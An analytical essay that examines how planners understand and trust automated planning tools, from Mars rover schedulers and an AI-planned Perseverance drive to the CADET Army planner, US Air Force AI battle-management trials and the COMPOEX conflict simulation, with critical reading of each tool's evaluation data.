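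Barrett and colleagues also describe a side effect of the conditions in MAPGEN. The team usually chained the scientists' activities together, so that when a planner shortened one, she could easily slide the others forward to fill the gap. But moving an activity to another day broke the chain, and was so difficult in the time available that people rarely asked for it. Although the conditions were visible and editable, they probably discouraged some changes that would have improved the plan.

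### Crosscheck and the missing activity

For Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, JPL developed Copilot, software that plans a whole day by itself, as "plan all" had done. Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. JPL chose this simple method because it also wanted to run it on the rover, where the available computing power is several thousand times less than a typical laptop's. If Copilot can't find a time for an activity, it leaves the activity out. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that shows planners why an activity was left out.

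Crosscheck first finds the point in the priority order at which the missing activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with only the first half of the higher-priority activities in the plan. If the missing activity now fits, the obstacle is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Crosscheck keeps halving the range, so it needs about six runs to search 64 activities.

It then works out when each condition on its own would allow the activity, and looks for the smallest group of conditions whose allowed times have no time in common. For example, an activity may have to start before 11:00 but depend on another that doesn't finish until noon. The planner can then allow a later start or try to get the other activity done sooner. In realistic plans the group never contained more than three conditions, compared with hundreds in MAPGEN's lists.

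Energy shortages are harder to explain because any earlier activity can contribute to them. Crosscheck ranks the activities before a chosen moment by how much energy they use. In one example, heating the rover's driving mechanism used the most (about 232 watt-hours), followed by heating its arm (about 162). The software adds these heating periods itself, and they take longer when Mars is colder, so a planner might save energy by moving a drive to a warmer hour. But the list could mislead planners because it included activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have caused the shortage.

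Agrawal and colleagues held weekly test sessions with the science planners who would use Crosscheck. They report that the planners could usually tell from its notes what to change. People with no background in scheduling didn't know terms such as "valid intervals" and had to understand how Copilot worked before they could follow everything on the screen. The developers hoped that Crosscheck would build trust, but they give no measure of trust and no count of successful diagnoses.

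Since October 2023, Perseverance has also been able to revise its own schedule on Mars (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*). This corrects for planners' overly cautious time estimates. On Curiosity, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted. If an activity ends early, Perseverance can start the next one sooner or go to sleep to save energy. The software therefore keeps checking the assumed durations after people have approved the plan.

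The software reschedules about 16 times in an average Martian day and has done so as many as 55 times, so planners can't approve each version. JPL based its trust in the software on extensive testing, which included converting plans the rover had already carried out and running them through the new system. Engineers can also rerun the scheduling on Earth afterwards, from the rover's starting conditions, to see why the software made each choice.

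### Two drives planned with generative AI

People normally plan Perseverance's drives by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover can steer around obstacles between them. In December 2025, JPL let Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, choose the waypoints for two drives using photographs taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

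Claude's reasoning can't be rerun step by step like Copilot's, but the engineers could check its route as they would check their own. Claude wrote its commands in the language the rover's drivers already use. Before sending them, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The drivers also reviewed the route, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they found it needed only minor changes. Neither account mentions Claude explaining why it preferred one path to another.

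JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time. Both drives succeeded, but two drives are too few to show how reliably the engineers would catch a bad route. In one correction, they divided the route through a narrow corridor between sand ripples more finely than Claude had. Sand is a serious hazard, since Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never moved again. The engineers could see the ripples more clearly in ground-level photographs from the rover's cameras, which Claude hadn't seen. JPL states that Claude used the same images and data that human planners rely on, so an engineer who had read only that description might not have known to compare the route with those photographs.

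## Complete battle plans written by software: CADET and the US Air Force trials

The Mars rover planners rarely used "plan all" because they found its plans hard to explain at the approval meeting. The designers of CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), an experimental tool for the US Army, made a similar function the normal way to work. CADET took an officer's outline of a battle and wrote a complete, detailed plan in about 20 seconds. Its development began in 1996, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016). In 2025 and 2026, the US Air Force tried AI tools that write plans even faster. Both projects compared plans made with software to plans people made without it, so they offer some evidence about the quality of the plans as well as what planners wanted.

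### From a sketch to 500 activities

An Army commander planning an attack usually outlines at least three candidate plans, called courses of action. Each outline consists of a map with symbols and arrows and a short statement of who attacks what. A staff of three or four officers then spends several hours working out the details. They assign tasks and routes to units, estimate losses and supplies, and consider how the enemy might respond. They record the result in a synchronisation matrix, a large table with a column for each time period and a row for each function, such as manoeuvre, intelligence or supply. The commander compares the plans and chooses one.

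CADET took over most of the staff's part, as Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, explain:

1. The planner enters the sketch and statement. These give CADET the units on both sides, the terrain, and between 2 and 20 main activities, including what she expects the enemy to do. CADET uses default values for details she leaves out.
2. CADET picks an urgent or tightly timed activity and splits it into smaller ones, using written rules. Laying a minefield, for example, becomes a move to within firing range and, if the unit is short of mines, a resupply.
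3. It gives each new activity a unit, a time and a route, and estimates the losses, fuel and ammunition.
4. It adds likely enemy reactions, also from written rules, and a response to each.
5. It repeats this, adding 10 to 20 activities at a time, until the plan is complete. A finished plan can contain up to 500.
6. The planner reviews the plan as a table or as moving symbols on a map. She can change the sketch and run CADET again, or edit the detailed plan directly.

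Suppose one brigade has to pass through another's lines to attack. Both are vulnerable to artillery during the passage. If the enemy has guns in range, a rule in CADET has them open fire 15 to 30 minutes before the passage begins. CADET then schedules actions to find the guns and fire back at them. It doesn't include the enemy's next reaction. The developers found that another round added detail without making the plan more useful, because it was already uncertain whether the enemy would fire at all.

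If the planner learns that the enemy's guns have left, she can remove them from the sketch and run CADET again. The new plan will contain neither the bombardment nor the responses to it.

A planner could see the assumptions she had entered, but others were less visible. In the published formula for losses, an attacker's casualties depend on the ratio of the defender's strength to the attacker's, raised to the power of 0.41. Doubling the attacking force therefore cuts its losses by about 25%, if nothing else changes. The developers started from a military analyst's equations, but Ground and colleagues report that the results didn't match what users expected, so the developers adjusted the equations until the results agreed with estimates from panels of officers. This probably made the figures easier to accept, and the officers may well have been right. But a planner who thought a casualty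 figure looked realistic was partly comparing her opinion with that of other officers, and she might have mistaken the figure for an independent calculation.

A planner could click on an entry in the table to see which unit was involved and where. CADET also had an editor that let people with no programming experience change many of its rules. Kott and colleagues don't mention any way to see which rule produced a particular entry, which a planner would need to know before correcting the rule.

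### Why the whole plan came first

A planner could also stop CADET after every ten or so new tasks to review its work and make changes. But the designers emphasized producing a complete plan for the planner to edit afterwards. They wanted to spare planners the time that this back-and-forth, known as mixed initiative, takes. They expected CADET to become part of a larger system with its own screens, so they avoided a method that depended heavily on screen design. They also thought that researchers still understood mixed initiative poorly and that their own problem was already complicated enough.

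CADET's developers hoped that planners would use it like a spreadsheet, changing a few entries in the sketch and seeing the new plan within seconds. This is a reasonable alternative to building a plan step by step. A planner who is unsure whether to attack from the north or the east can run both and compare the estimated losses. She learns how the plan responds to her choices, although she doesn't see how CADET worked out the details.

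Users typically went through the steps only a few times. Once they were familiar with CADET and confident in its conclusions, they let it write the whole plan. This suggests that a step-by-step view can help people get to know a tool even if they later stop using the view. Their confidence therefore rested on a few early runs, and Kott and colleagues don't report whether it was justified. A planner who had only watched CADET plan attacks across open country, for example, would have had little basis for trusting it in a city.

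MAPGEN didn't let planners work with a plan that broke a rule, but CADET did. If it couldn't find enough ammunition or time for an activity, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. The developers had found that officers could often solve such problems using knowledge that CADET lacked, or were willing to take the risk. Officers also judged these problems better when they could see the whole plan. Sometimes the fault lay in the commander's original sketch, which CADET wasn't allowed to change.

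The finished plan could also reveal a mistake in the planner's assumptions. Ground and colleagues describe officers who wanted drones to watch a target continuously but generally overlooked the time needed for refuelling and maintenance. If a drone can watch for four hours and needs another four to fly home, refuel and return, keeping one overhead takes two drones. An officer planning a single flight might not notice this, but a schedule covering the whole day makes it obvious.

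### Art, science and predictable plans

While collecting knowledge for CADET, the developers interviewed experienced military planners, who disagreed about whether such a tool would be useful. Some thought it would greatly help beginners. Others regarded tactical planning as more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate part of it. Still others argued that a computer's plans would inevitably be simplistic and predictable to the enemy.

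The objection about predictability is sound, because CADET worked from fixed rules. An enemy who obtained a copy could learn how it usually protected a brigade passing through another's lines, and then place guns where they would be hard to find. Human staffs also have habits and train from published manuals, but their habits vary from staff to staff. Planners could reduce the problem by editing the plans or rewriting the rules, if they had time.

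CADET left much to the commander, who still had to devise the overall manoeuvre. Kott and Ownby (2015) write in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that CADET did not try to invent a strategy and could not reason about deception, which is a large part of warfare. It also ignored fear, confusion and the mistakes people make in battle. A commander who knew this could concentrate on those matters while CADET did the arithmetic.

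### Nine judges and 20 packages

The developers answered the objections with a blind test. They took five brigade-attack scenarios from Army exercises and found the sketches and handwritten tables that the staffs had produced at the time. They ran CADET on the same sketches. Because they expected planners to edit CADET's work in normal use, they had a retired Army officer review its plans. The officer changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries.

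The researchers also wanted to know whether judges would mark a plan up or down for looking computer-made, so they prepared each plan in two styles. They tidied one copy of each staff plan by correcting the spelling and standardising the abbreviations, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to one copy of each CADET plan to make it look handmade. This gave them 20 packages, each with a sketch, a statement, a table and a questionnaire.

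| Who made the plan | Style of the table | Packages | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Handmade | 5 | 3.9 |
| Staff | Computer-made | 5 | about 5.0 |
| CADET, with light editing | Computer-made | 5 | 4.4 |
| CADET, with light editing | Handmade | 5 | about 4.0 |

Kott and colleagues state two of these means, and the two approximate ones follow from their overall averages and the range they give.

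The nine judges were Army and Marine officers, mostly on active duty and mostly colonels or lieutenant colonels. Each received four random packages, all from different scenarios, and nobody told them how the plans had been made. They gave each plan one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility, another for completeness and thoroughness, and a third for how it compared with plans they usually saw. According to the instructions, a 5 meant typical quality for the time.

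CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, so both scored slightly below typical. Ground and colleagues add that CADET did better in two scenarios, worse in two and exactly the same in one. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET makes planning dramatically faster "without loss of quality".

The test was too small to support that conclusion. Nine judges each graded four packages, giving 36 grades, about 18 for CADET and 18 for the staffs. The grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18), or about 0.67. Roughly doubling this gives a 95% margin of error of 1.3 points either way. CADET scored 0.2 points lower, so the results are compatible with its plans being anywhere from 1.5 points worse to 1.1 points better.

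The test didn't detect a difference, but it could easily have missed one that a commander would care about. About 120 gradings a side would have reduced the margin to half a point. Even the 1.3 is approximate, because the calculation assumes the gradings were independent, although each judge gave several and most plans had more than one judge.

Kott and colleagues also compare the undisguised plans, where CADET leads by 4.4 to 3.9, but CADET's tables were tidy and the staffs' were not. When both had the computer-made style, the staffs led by about 5.0 to 4.4. Tidying the staff plans seems to have raised their grade by about a point without changing their content, which would fit Lee and See's evidence that appearance affects trust. But with only about nine gradings in each group, the increase could easily be chance.

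The saving in time is much clearer, although the figures are rough. People who had taken part in similar exercises estimated that four or five officers would need three to four hours for each plan, or about 16 person-hours. CADET took less than 2 minutes to run and its output took about 20 minutes to review, which the developers counted as 0.4 person-hours, a fortieth of the manual figure. This leaves out the time to enter the sketch, because the developers expected sketches to arrive in digital form. If one person spent an hour entering it, CADET would still need less than a tenth of the person-hours.

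Kott and Ownby report that CADET's plans looked sophisticated to the judges and seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead. They call this "largely an illusion", because CADET did not look ahead. It worked backwards from the main events in the commander's sketch and added preparations for them. A planner who shared the judges' impression might trust CADET to foresee an enemy move that neither its rules nor the sketch included.

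The test also provided little evidence about predictability, because nobody asked the judges to guess what CADET would do next. The judges graded finished plans without using the tool, so their grades can't show whether planners would have noticed its mistakes.

### Two teams at Fort Leavenworth

A later experiment came closer to normal staff work. An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, gave the same planning tasks to two teams of eight officers, all majors or lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service. One team worked by hand and the other used a set of decision aids that included CADET. The experimenters wanted to know whether the aids would make officers plan by the book, discourage intuition and produce predictable plans.

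Kott and colleagues report that the team with the aids finished much faster and that the two teams' plans were of comparable quality. They write that the observations "dispelled the concerns", and add that officers who can try out many courses of action quickly might become more creative. This is plausible, since a staff with a few hours for one plan has little time to explore an unusual idea. But the experiment had only one team with the aids and one without, so a difference in ability between the teams could have hidden a harmful effect of the aids. The developers hoped for a gain in creativity but did not measure it.

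### Reading a table that somebody else made

CADET presented its plans in the Army's standard table, so its developers didn't expect users to have trouble reading them. Officers had used these tables throughout their careers, yet they had some difficulty understanding the ones CADET produced. Kott and colleagues suggest that the table may work well only as shorthand for a person's own thinking.

For example, a staff officer writes "Second Battalion waits, 20 minutes" in one cell. When she rereads it, she remembers that the battalion is waiting for a bridge, and that a colleague wanted to send it by another road, which turned out to be too narrow. Another officer who reads the cell learns only that the battalion waits. If the bridge is destroyed, the first officer will know at once that this part of the plan has failed, but the second may not realise that it depended on the bridge.

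The length of CADET's plans made this harder. Some judges strongly disliked the detail and seem to have thought a staff had wasted time on it. A planner who spent 20 minutes reviewing a plan with 500 activities would have 2.4 seconds for each one. She could check that nothing looked absurd, but she couldn't reconstruct the reasons for most of them. As the developers suggest, hiding minor activities would make the table easier to read, but it would also hide any mistakes in them.

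Planners learn a plan's assumptions by building it, so a planner who receives a finished plan has to work them out from the result. The rover planners avoided this problem by adding a few activities at a time. CADET's users could have done the same, but mostly chose not to once they felt confident. A complete plan therefore saves time partly by skipping work that would have helped the planner understand it.

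### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025, the Air Force ran three short trials of software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The trials were called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and a team of military programmers had two weeks to build software for the second trial, DASH-2, in July. The task in DASH-2 was to choose the best available weapons for a set of targets.

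Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that people using traditional methods had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. But Claude said the software's plans weren't all completely workable, and that the errors were subtle. For example, he said, the software might match a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without considering that the sky was cloudy. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports this example.

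The eight seconds don't include the time needed to find such errors. If a battle manager takes two minutes to check each of the ten plans, she needs 20 minutes, which is longer than the people took to write their three. She can save time by checking only the plans at the top of the list, but then she depends on the software's ranking.

The Air Force's own account is more positive. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Claude, because people may have made just as many mistakes, but Henley gives no error counts for either. She reports that about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. One flaw therefore caused at least two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations.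 If the flaw was a missing factor, such as the weather, a list of the factors the tool considered might have helped a battle manager find it.

DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), by a reporter who watched part of the trial, gives the best published description of what battle managers saw. It reports that the software showed them a ranked list of options and often gave reasons for the ranking, which made them more confident in their decisions. But such reasons usually cover what the software considered, and Claude's example concerned something it had left out. The software could correctly explain that a weapon is close to the target and ready to fire without mentioning the clouds.

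None of the published accounts describes a way for battle managers to change an assumption on the screen. During the trial in Las Vegas, however, they could talk to the developers, who often sat next to them and improved the software in response to their comments. This worked well, but battle managers in a war would be unlikely to have developers beside them.

The software also suggested options that the battle managers might not have thought of. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, although a space-based sensor might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Suggestions from outside a planner's experience may be the most valuable, but she is least able to check them.

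### 97% against 48%

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the software had to produce courses of action for a wider range of problems, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, or protecting a Navy vessel that had broken down and was drifting. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

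Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, explained why these figures need caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under stress. One had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software both received about 20 pages of background material, including spreadsheets of weapons data, but the people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The 48% therefore measures how people performed on a hard, unfamiliar test, and they would presumably do better at their usual work.

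The 97% came from a single company, which had carefully prepared the material for its software by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages. In a real operation, somebody would have to do this again whenever the information changed, and might make mistakes. The comparison is also between the best of seven teams' tools and typical human performance. Comparing it with the best human crew would have been fairer, but neither account gives that crew's score or the scores of the other tools.

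Henley also doesn't identify who decided which plans were viable, and Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation only to the Air Force. Neither account says how many plans there were or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a viable plan as essentially one that could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. A plan could meet that definition and still be a poor choice. CADET's test was small, but its developers published enough detail for readers to see its weaknesses.

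The published accounts of DASH-3 give even less detail about the tools' assumptions than those of DASH-2. They describe what went into the software and how good its plans were, but not whether battle managers could see or change its assumptions. The simulation still did not include weather, which staff introduced by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of error Claude described two months after the earlier trial.

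First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more. She described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. Her attitude is encouraging because it leaves room for correcting the plan. Henley writes that trust in the software rose steadily during the trial, but gives no measure of it and doesn't say whether participants trusted the better tools more than the worse ones. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

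Better software may make plans harder to review. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that a persuasive, well-written plan can hide a weak assumption, and that reviewing a plan at machine speed is a different task from building it. Suppose a battle manager reviews 100 plans from a tool as good as the best one in DASH-3. About three will be faulty, and she may have approved dozens of good plans in a row before she reaches one. The commentary also warns that an enemy could mislead the software with decoys and false signals. The resulting plans might look just as convincing, and a staff that had lost its experienced planners would have trouble noticing the deception. The commentary therefore recommends that headquarters cut jobs that produce information before cutting the jobs of people who can challenge it.

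### Three tools in a row

In May 2026, the Air Force combined several of these functions in a trial called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the forces that could do it, and a third added the support they would need and produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation used tools from three teams, connected by software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

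In such a chain, each tool's output becomes an assumption for the next. If the first tool misidentifies a fishing boat as a patrol boat, the second may choose a weapon well suited to patrol boats and the third may plan a safe route for the aircraft carrying it. The final plan would be consistent, but it would target a fishing boat. Errors can also add up. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

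Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes participants whose job was to test the tools' decision logic and report its limits to the developers sitting behind them. Tools from different companies all used the same screen design. This saves training but may make it harder for battle managers to learn which companies' tools are reliable. Henley doesn't say whether the screen showed which tool had produced each part of a plan, or whether people could correct the first tool's answer before the second one used it.

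Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time. Some of the gain may have come from a week's practice. Henley does not say how many of the plans were workable, and the analysis was still under way when Ohlund described the results to DefenseScoop. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a further trial in which participants could see measurements of how each run had gone while the trial continued. Such quick feedback could help people learn when to rely on a tool, provided it covers the quality of the plans as well as how quickly they are produced.

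### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab, next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, though other counts are lower. The strike may be a case of planners relying on outdated information that nobody had rechecked. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old, and that commanders in a hurry set aside built-in alerts calling for it to be verified again. Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon investigation found some staff had expected Maven, Palantir's military AI system, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for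 the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main target database. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding doesn't settle what part software played. The news reports don't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what it showed about the age of the information, or whether the people who approved the strike saw an alert about it.

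## Simulating a whole country: COMPOEX and the rejection of the Africa Study

CADET's designers could start from established estimates of how guns, tanks and trucks perform. Nobody has comparable figures for a whole country, where arresting a militia leader might calm one province and bring down the governor of the next. In 2004, DARPA and the US Joint Forces Command began a programme to simulate such consequences. COMPOEX, short for Conflict Modeling, Planning, and Outcomes Experimentation, linked models of a country's politics, economy, security and infrastructure so that officers and civilian officials could try out an intervention together. Planners who tested it thought it was better for exploring a conflict than for predicting one. The Pentagon then used it to study a possible war in Africa, but got no usable results.

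### An intervention on 25 laptops

Before an exercise, specialists collected information about the country and drew diagrams of who influenced whom and how money and supplies moved. They turned the diagrams into computer models by adapting ready-made parts from a library. Kott, Hansberger and colleagues (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment of International Interventions*, describe how up to 25 planners then used the models on networked laptops:

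1. The planners discuss what is causing the conflict. If they disagree, the specialists can build more than one version of the model.
2. They run the model without any intervention, to see what it projects. Corruption might rise, for example, while the economy stagnates.
3. Separate groups for security, governance and reconstruction enter their actions on a shared timeline. For an investment, they give the start date, length, rate of spending, region and industry.
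4. They simulate each group's plan alone and then all the plans together, which can reveal that one group's actions undo another's.
5. They change the actions and run the simulation again.

Planners could also see some of the reasons for a result. *A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools* (Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber, 2014) describes a screen that showed which variables had caused a change and which others it affected. A planner surprised by a rise in corruption could trace its causes. Planners could freely change the actions of their own side, including their timing and strength. But the developers had built the models before the main exercise, and it was mostly they who could change the assumptions about how the country worked.

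### Running one plan under two theories

In spring 2007, the programme held a workshop on the war in Afghanistan for military officers, US officials and a non-governmental organisation. The participants disagreed about the underlying causes of the conflict. The developers modelled both views, and planners later ran their plans in both models.

A made-up example shows what planners can learn this way. A militia gains 200 recruits a month. One group of planners thinks young men join because they have no work, and estimates that every 1,000 jobs would reduce recruitment by 10 a month. Another group thinks they join out of anger at corrupt officials. It expects jobs to make no difference, but estimates that every $1 million stolen from public funds adds 15 recruits a month. The planners are considering a $10 million road-building programme that would create 5,000 jobs, and they expect the officials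 who hand out the wages to steal a fifth of the money. Paying workers directly would prevent the theft but cost more to run, leaving enough for 4,000 jobs.

| Plan | Monthly recruits if unemployment is the cause | Monthly recruits if corruption is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 200 | 200 |
| 5,000 jobs, paid through officials | 150 | 230 |
| 4,000 jobs, paid directly | 160 | 200 |

The two groups could argue at length about the original programme, because it helps under one theory and does harm under the other. They can agree on direct payment without settling the argument, because it is nearly as good as the original programme if the first group is right and does no harm if the second group is right. They could also try the original programme in one district and count recruits there, since the two theories predict opposite changes.

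Both columns are wrong if men join because the militia threatens their families. Two theories is also a small number compared with the hundreds of simulated futures that water managers use to test a single plan.

The rival theories seem to have had little influence on the finished plan in the COMPOEX exercise. Hansberger and colleagues asked participants whether the plan had more than one branch to allow for different theories and ambiguous data. The average rating was significantly below neutral, and civilians gave lower ratings than people with military backgrounds. Apparently, planners can see how a plan performs under a theory they reject and still write only one version of it when a deadline is approaching.

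### Four experiments with officers and officials

The programme tested COMPOEX four times in 18 months. The table gives the main results that Kott and colleagues report.

| Date and length | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006, two weeks | 9 senior leaders and 30 staff and support personnel | Two teams with different COMPOEX tools and one with conventional tools, on three scenarios | 10 to 44 unfavourable effects found by hand, up to 313 significant effects with the tools |
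| January 2007, one week | 10 planners and 10 support staff | A mostly military team and a mostly civilian one | With COMPOEX's displays, less experienced planners answered questions as well as experienced ones |
| March 2007, three days | 10 retired leaders | A team with traditional tools | COMPOEX's planning tool was at least as effective, with no extra workload |
| October 2007, two weeks | 25 planners and senior mentors | A separate staff planning for the same conflict | Over 400 actions examined in under ten days, against 150 in more than two months |

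The figure of 313 is less impressive than it looks. It is the highest number the teams with the tools reached, and it seems to cover important effects of every kind, while the 10 to 44 were all unfavourable. The researchers chose not to judge the quality of the teams' solutions, and nobody could check how many of the 313 effects would really have happened. In the version of COMPOEX that planners used in 2007, one screen listed the outcomes that passed a preset threshold. Lowering the threshold would have made the list longer even if nothing in the country had changed. A long list can still be useful, because a staff that has thought of 44 problems may have missed a serious one, but somebody has to read all 313 effects and decide which to take seriously.

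In the second experiment, the mostly military team delivered its reports on time. The mostly civilian team spent most of the week looking at the problem from different angles and didn't finish, which made its military members uncomfortable. Questioning assumptions takes time, so a test that scores planners on finished products penalizes them for it.

The October 2007 speed comparison has other weaknesses. Hansberger and colleagues give an even higher number of actions, 592 in five days, but they say the other staff's 150 actions were a "starter kit" that the staff had only slightly modified. The 150 may reflect the size of the list that staff started with rather than how fast it worked.

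Hansberger and colleagues also report that ten people, some of them full-time, built the COMPOEX models in about 600 hours over three and a half months, while the other staff spent about 8,000 hours on its own database and diagrams. One person working full-time for three and a half months would put in nearly 600 hours, so the first figure probably leaves out a lot of work. It also doesn't seem to include the time spent creating the library of ready-made parts.

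The same experiment tried to measure whether planners came to understand Afghanistan better. Participants rated how closely concepts such as "security" and "Afghan government" were related, and the researchers compared their pattern of ratings with that of a former adviser to the US embassy in Kabul. The similarity nearly doubled in nine days. This may reflect real learning, but the participants had also spent those days talking to each other, and no control group did the same without COMPOEX. Knowledgeable people at the workshop had also disagreed about what caused the war, so agreeing more with one expert didn't necessarily mean understanding the country better.

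Kott and colleagues conclude that the tools let planners produce comprehensive plans faster and in more depth. They ran the experiments as part of the programme, and one of them worked for BAE Systems, a defence company that wrote reports on COMPOEX. Hansberger and colleagues are more cautious, calling the results of the October experiment "only suggestive" because it lacked full experimental controls.

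### Trust near the middle of the scale

The October experiment is unusual among tests of military planning tools because it measured trust. Participants rated 13 statements from 1 to 7 on a modified version of the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. Their ratings clustered near the middle. Both published accounts take this to mean that participants neither distrusted the models nor trusted them too much.

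That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody knew how accurate the models were. To test calibration, the researchers could have put a serious mistake into one model, such as assuming that aid money always reduced corruption, and checked whether trust in that model fell.

The trust score also partly measured familiarity. One of the statements was "I am familiar with how the MRM generates its models", where the MRM is the linked set of models. A planner who had studied the models closely and found them unconvincing would agree with this statement, which would raise her trust score.

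The average doesn't show that the eight senior mentors trusted the models more than the 17 planners did. The mentors' trust rose slightly during the exercise, while the planners' trust fell. The planners may have lost some trust because they saw more of the models' faults. The three commanders spent less time with the tools each day as they turned to directing their teams, so people in senior roles may have seen mainly the results. The study can't confirm this explanation, and it doesn't report whether the changes were larger than chance would produce.

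### Exploring a conflict and predicting it

Participants also rated the models' predictive value at about 4 on average, the neutral point, but rated them much higher for exploring the environment. They reported having used the models so far more for explanation than for prediction. The developers had intended the models to be used this way, and participants may have picked this up during their week of training.

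Prediction requires more accurate figures from a model than exploration does. In the militia example, a planner who is exploring may notice that the road programme passes through corrupt officials, and ask an aid worker whether that has happened before. The model has helped her even if its figure of 15 recruits per million dollars is wrong. A planner who is predicting might take the 230 recruits literally and ask for enough troops to deal with them, so if the 15 is wrong, the force will be the wrong size.

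Even a model used only for exploration can mislead planners if it has a relationship backwards. If the model assumes that stolen money increases militia recruitment, but the money actually buys off commanders and reduces it, a planner could spend a week solving a problem that doesn't exist. An exploratory model can be less accurate than a predictive one, but it still needs to be checked.

Models for forecasting political unrest have a poor record. Duck of Minerva's *Political Models vs. Current Events* (2011) quotes a *Wired* report that US military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million on them in three years. There was no public sign that any of these models had predicted the uprising in Egypt that year, although a successful forecast could have stayed secret.

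### A war in Africa with eight models

The Pentagon needed something closer to prediction because it had to decide which forces to pay for. It regularly analyses scenarios of possible wars to help it decide, and in 2007 it added one about a large insurgency in Africa, similar to the one in Iraq from 2003 to 2006. Insurgency is a form of irregular warfare, in which governments and armed groups compete for influence over a population. In *OSD Perspective*, a presentation from the Pentagon's programme analysis office, Dunlap (2007) stated that analysing this kind of warfare "emphasizes social science phenomena". The analysts therefore needed more than their usual models of armies destroying each other.

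In *Strategic Analysis of Irregular Warfare*, Lukens (2010), an Army colonel on the analysis team, describes how the team combined a wargame with COMPOEX. Three groups of people played the insurgents, the US-led forces and the host country, and a fourth decided the results of their moves. They played four turns, each covering six months, and entered the events into eight linked models of the economy, the population, corruption, the rule of law, the media, political power, irregular warfare and counter-terrorism. The computer then continued the simulation to cover ten years in total.

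The Africa Study was finished in 2009 but gave the Pentagon nothing it could use to choose between programmes. Lukens writes that the leader of the analysis admitted this in briefings, and that Defense Secretary Robert Gates made his budget decisions without the study. Critics faulted it because nobody had validated the relationships in its models and because it was a black box.

Publishing the code would have helped very little, because the irregular warfare model alone had about 1,000 equations. COMPOEX could show an official which variables drove a result, but not whether those variables were really linked that way in the country.

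Lukens gives three reasons of his own for the failure. He argues that the economic and political models were too broad and introduced too much error. He objects that nobody could repeat the analysis, because it depended on what particular people did in the first two years. He also thinks system dynamics, the method behind several of the models, is unsuitable for warfare. It represents a system as feedback loops, and Lukens warns that one wrong equation could invalidate the whole model, as one cut wire can stop an electrical circuit.

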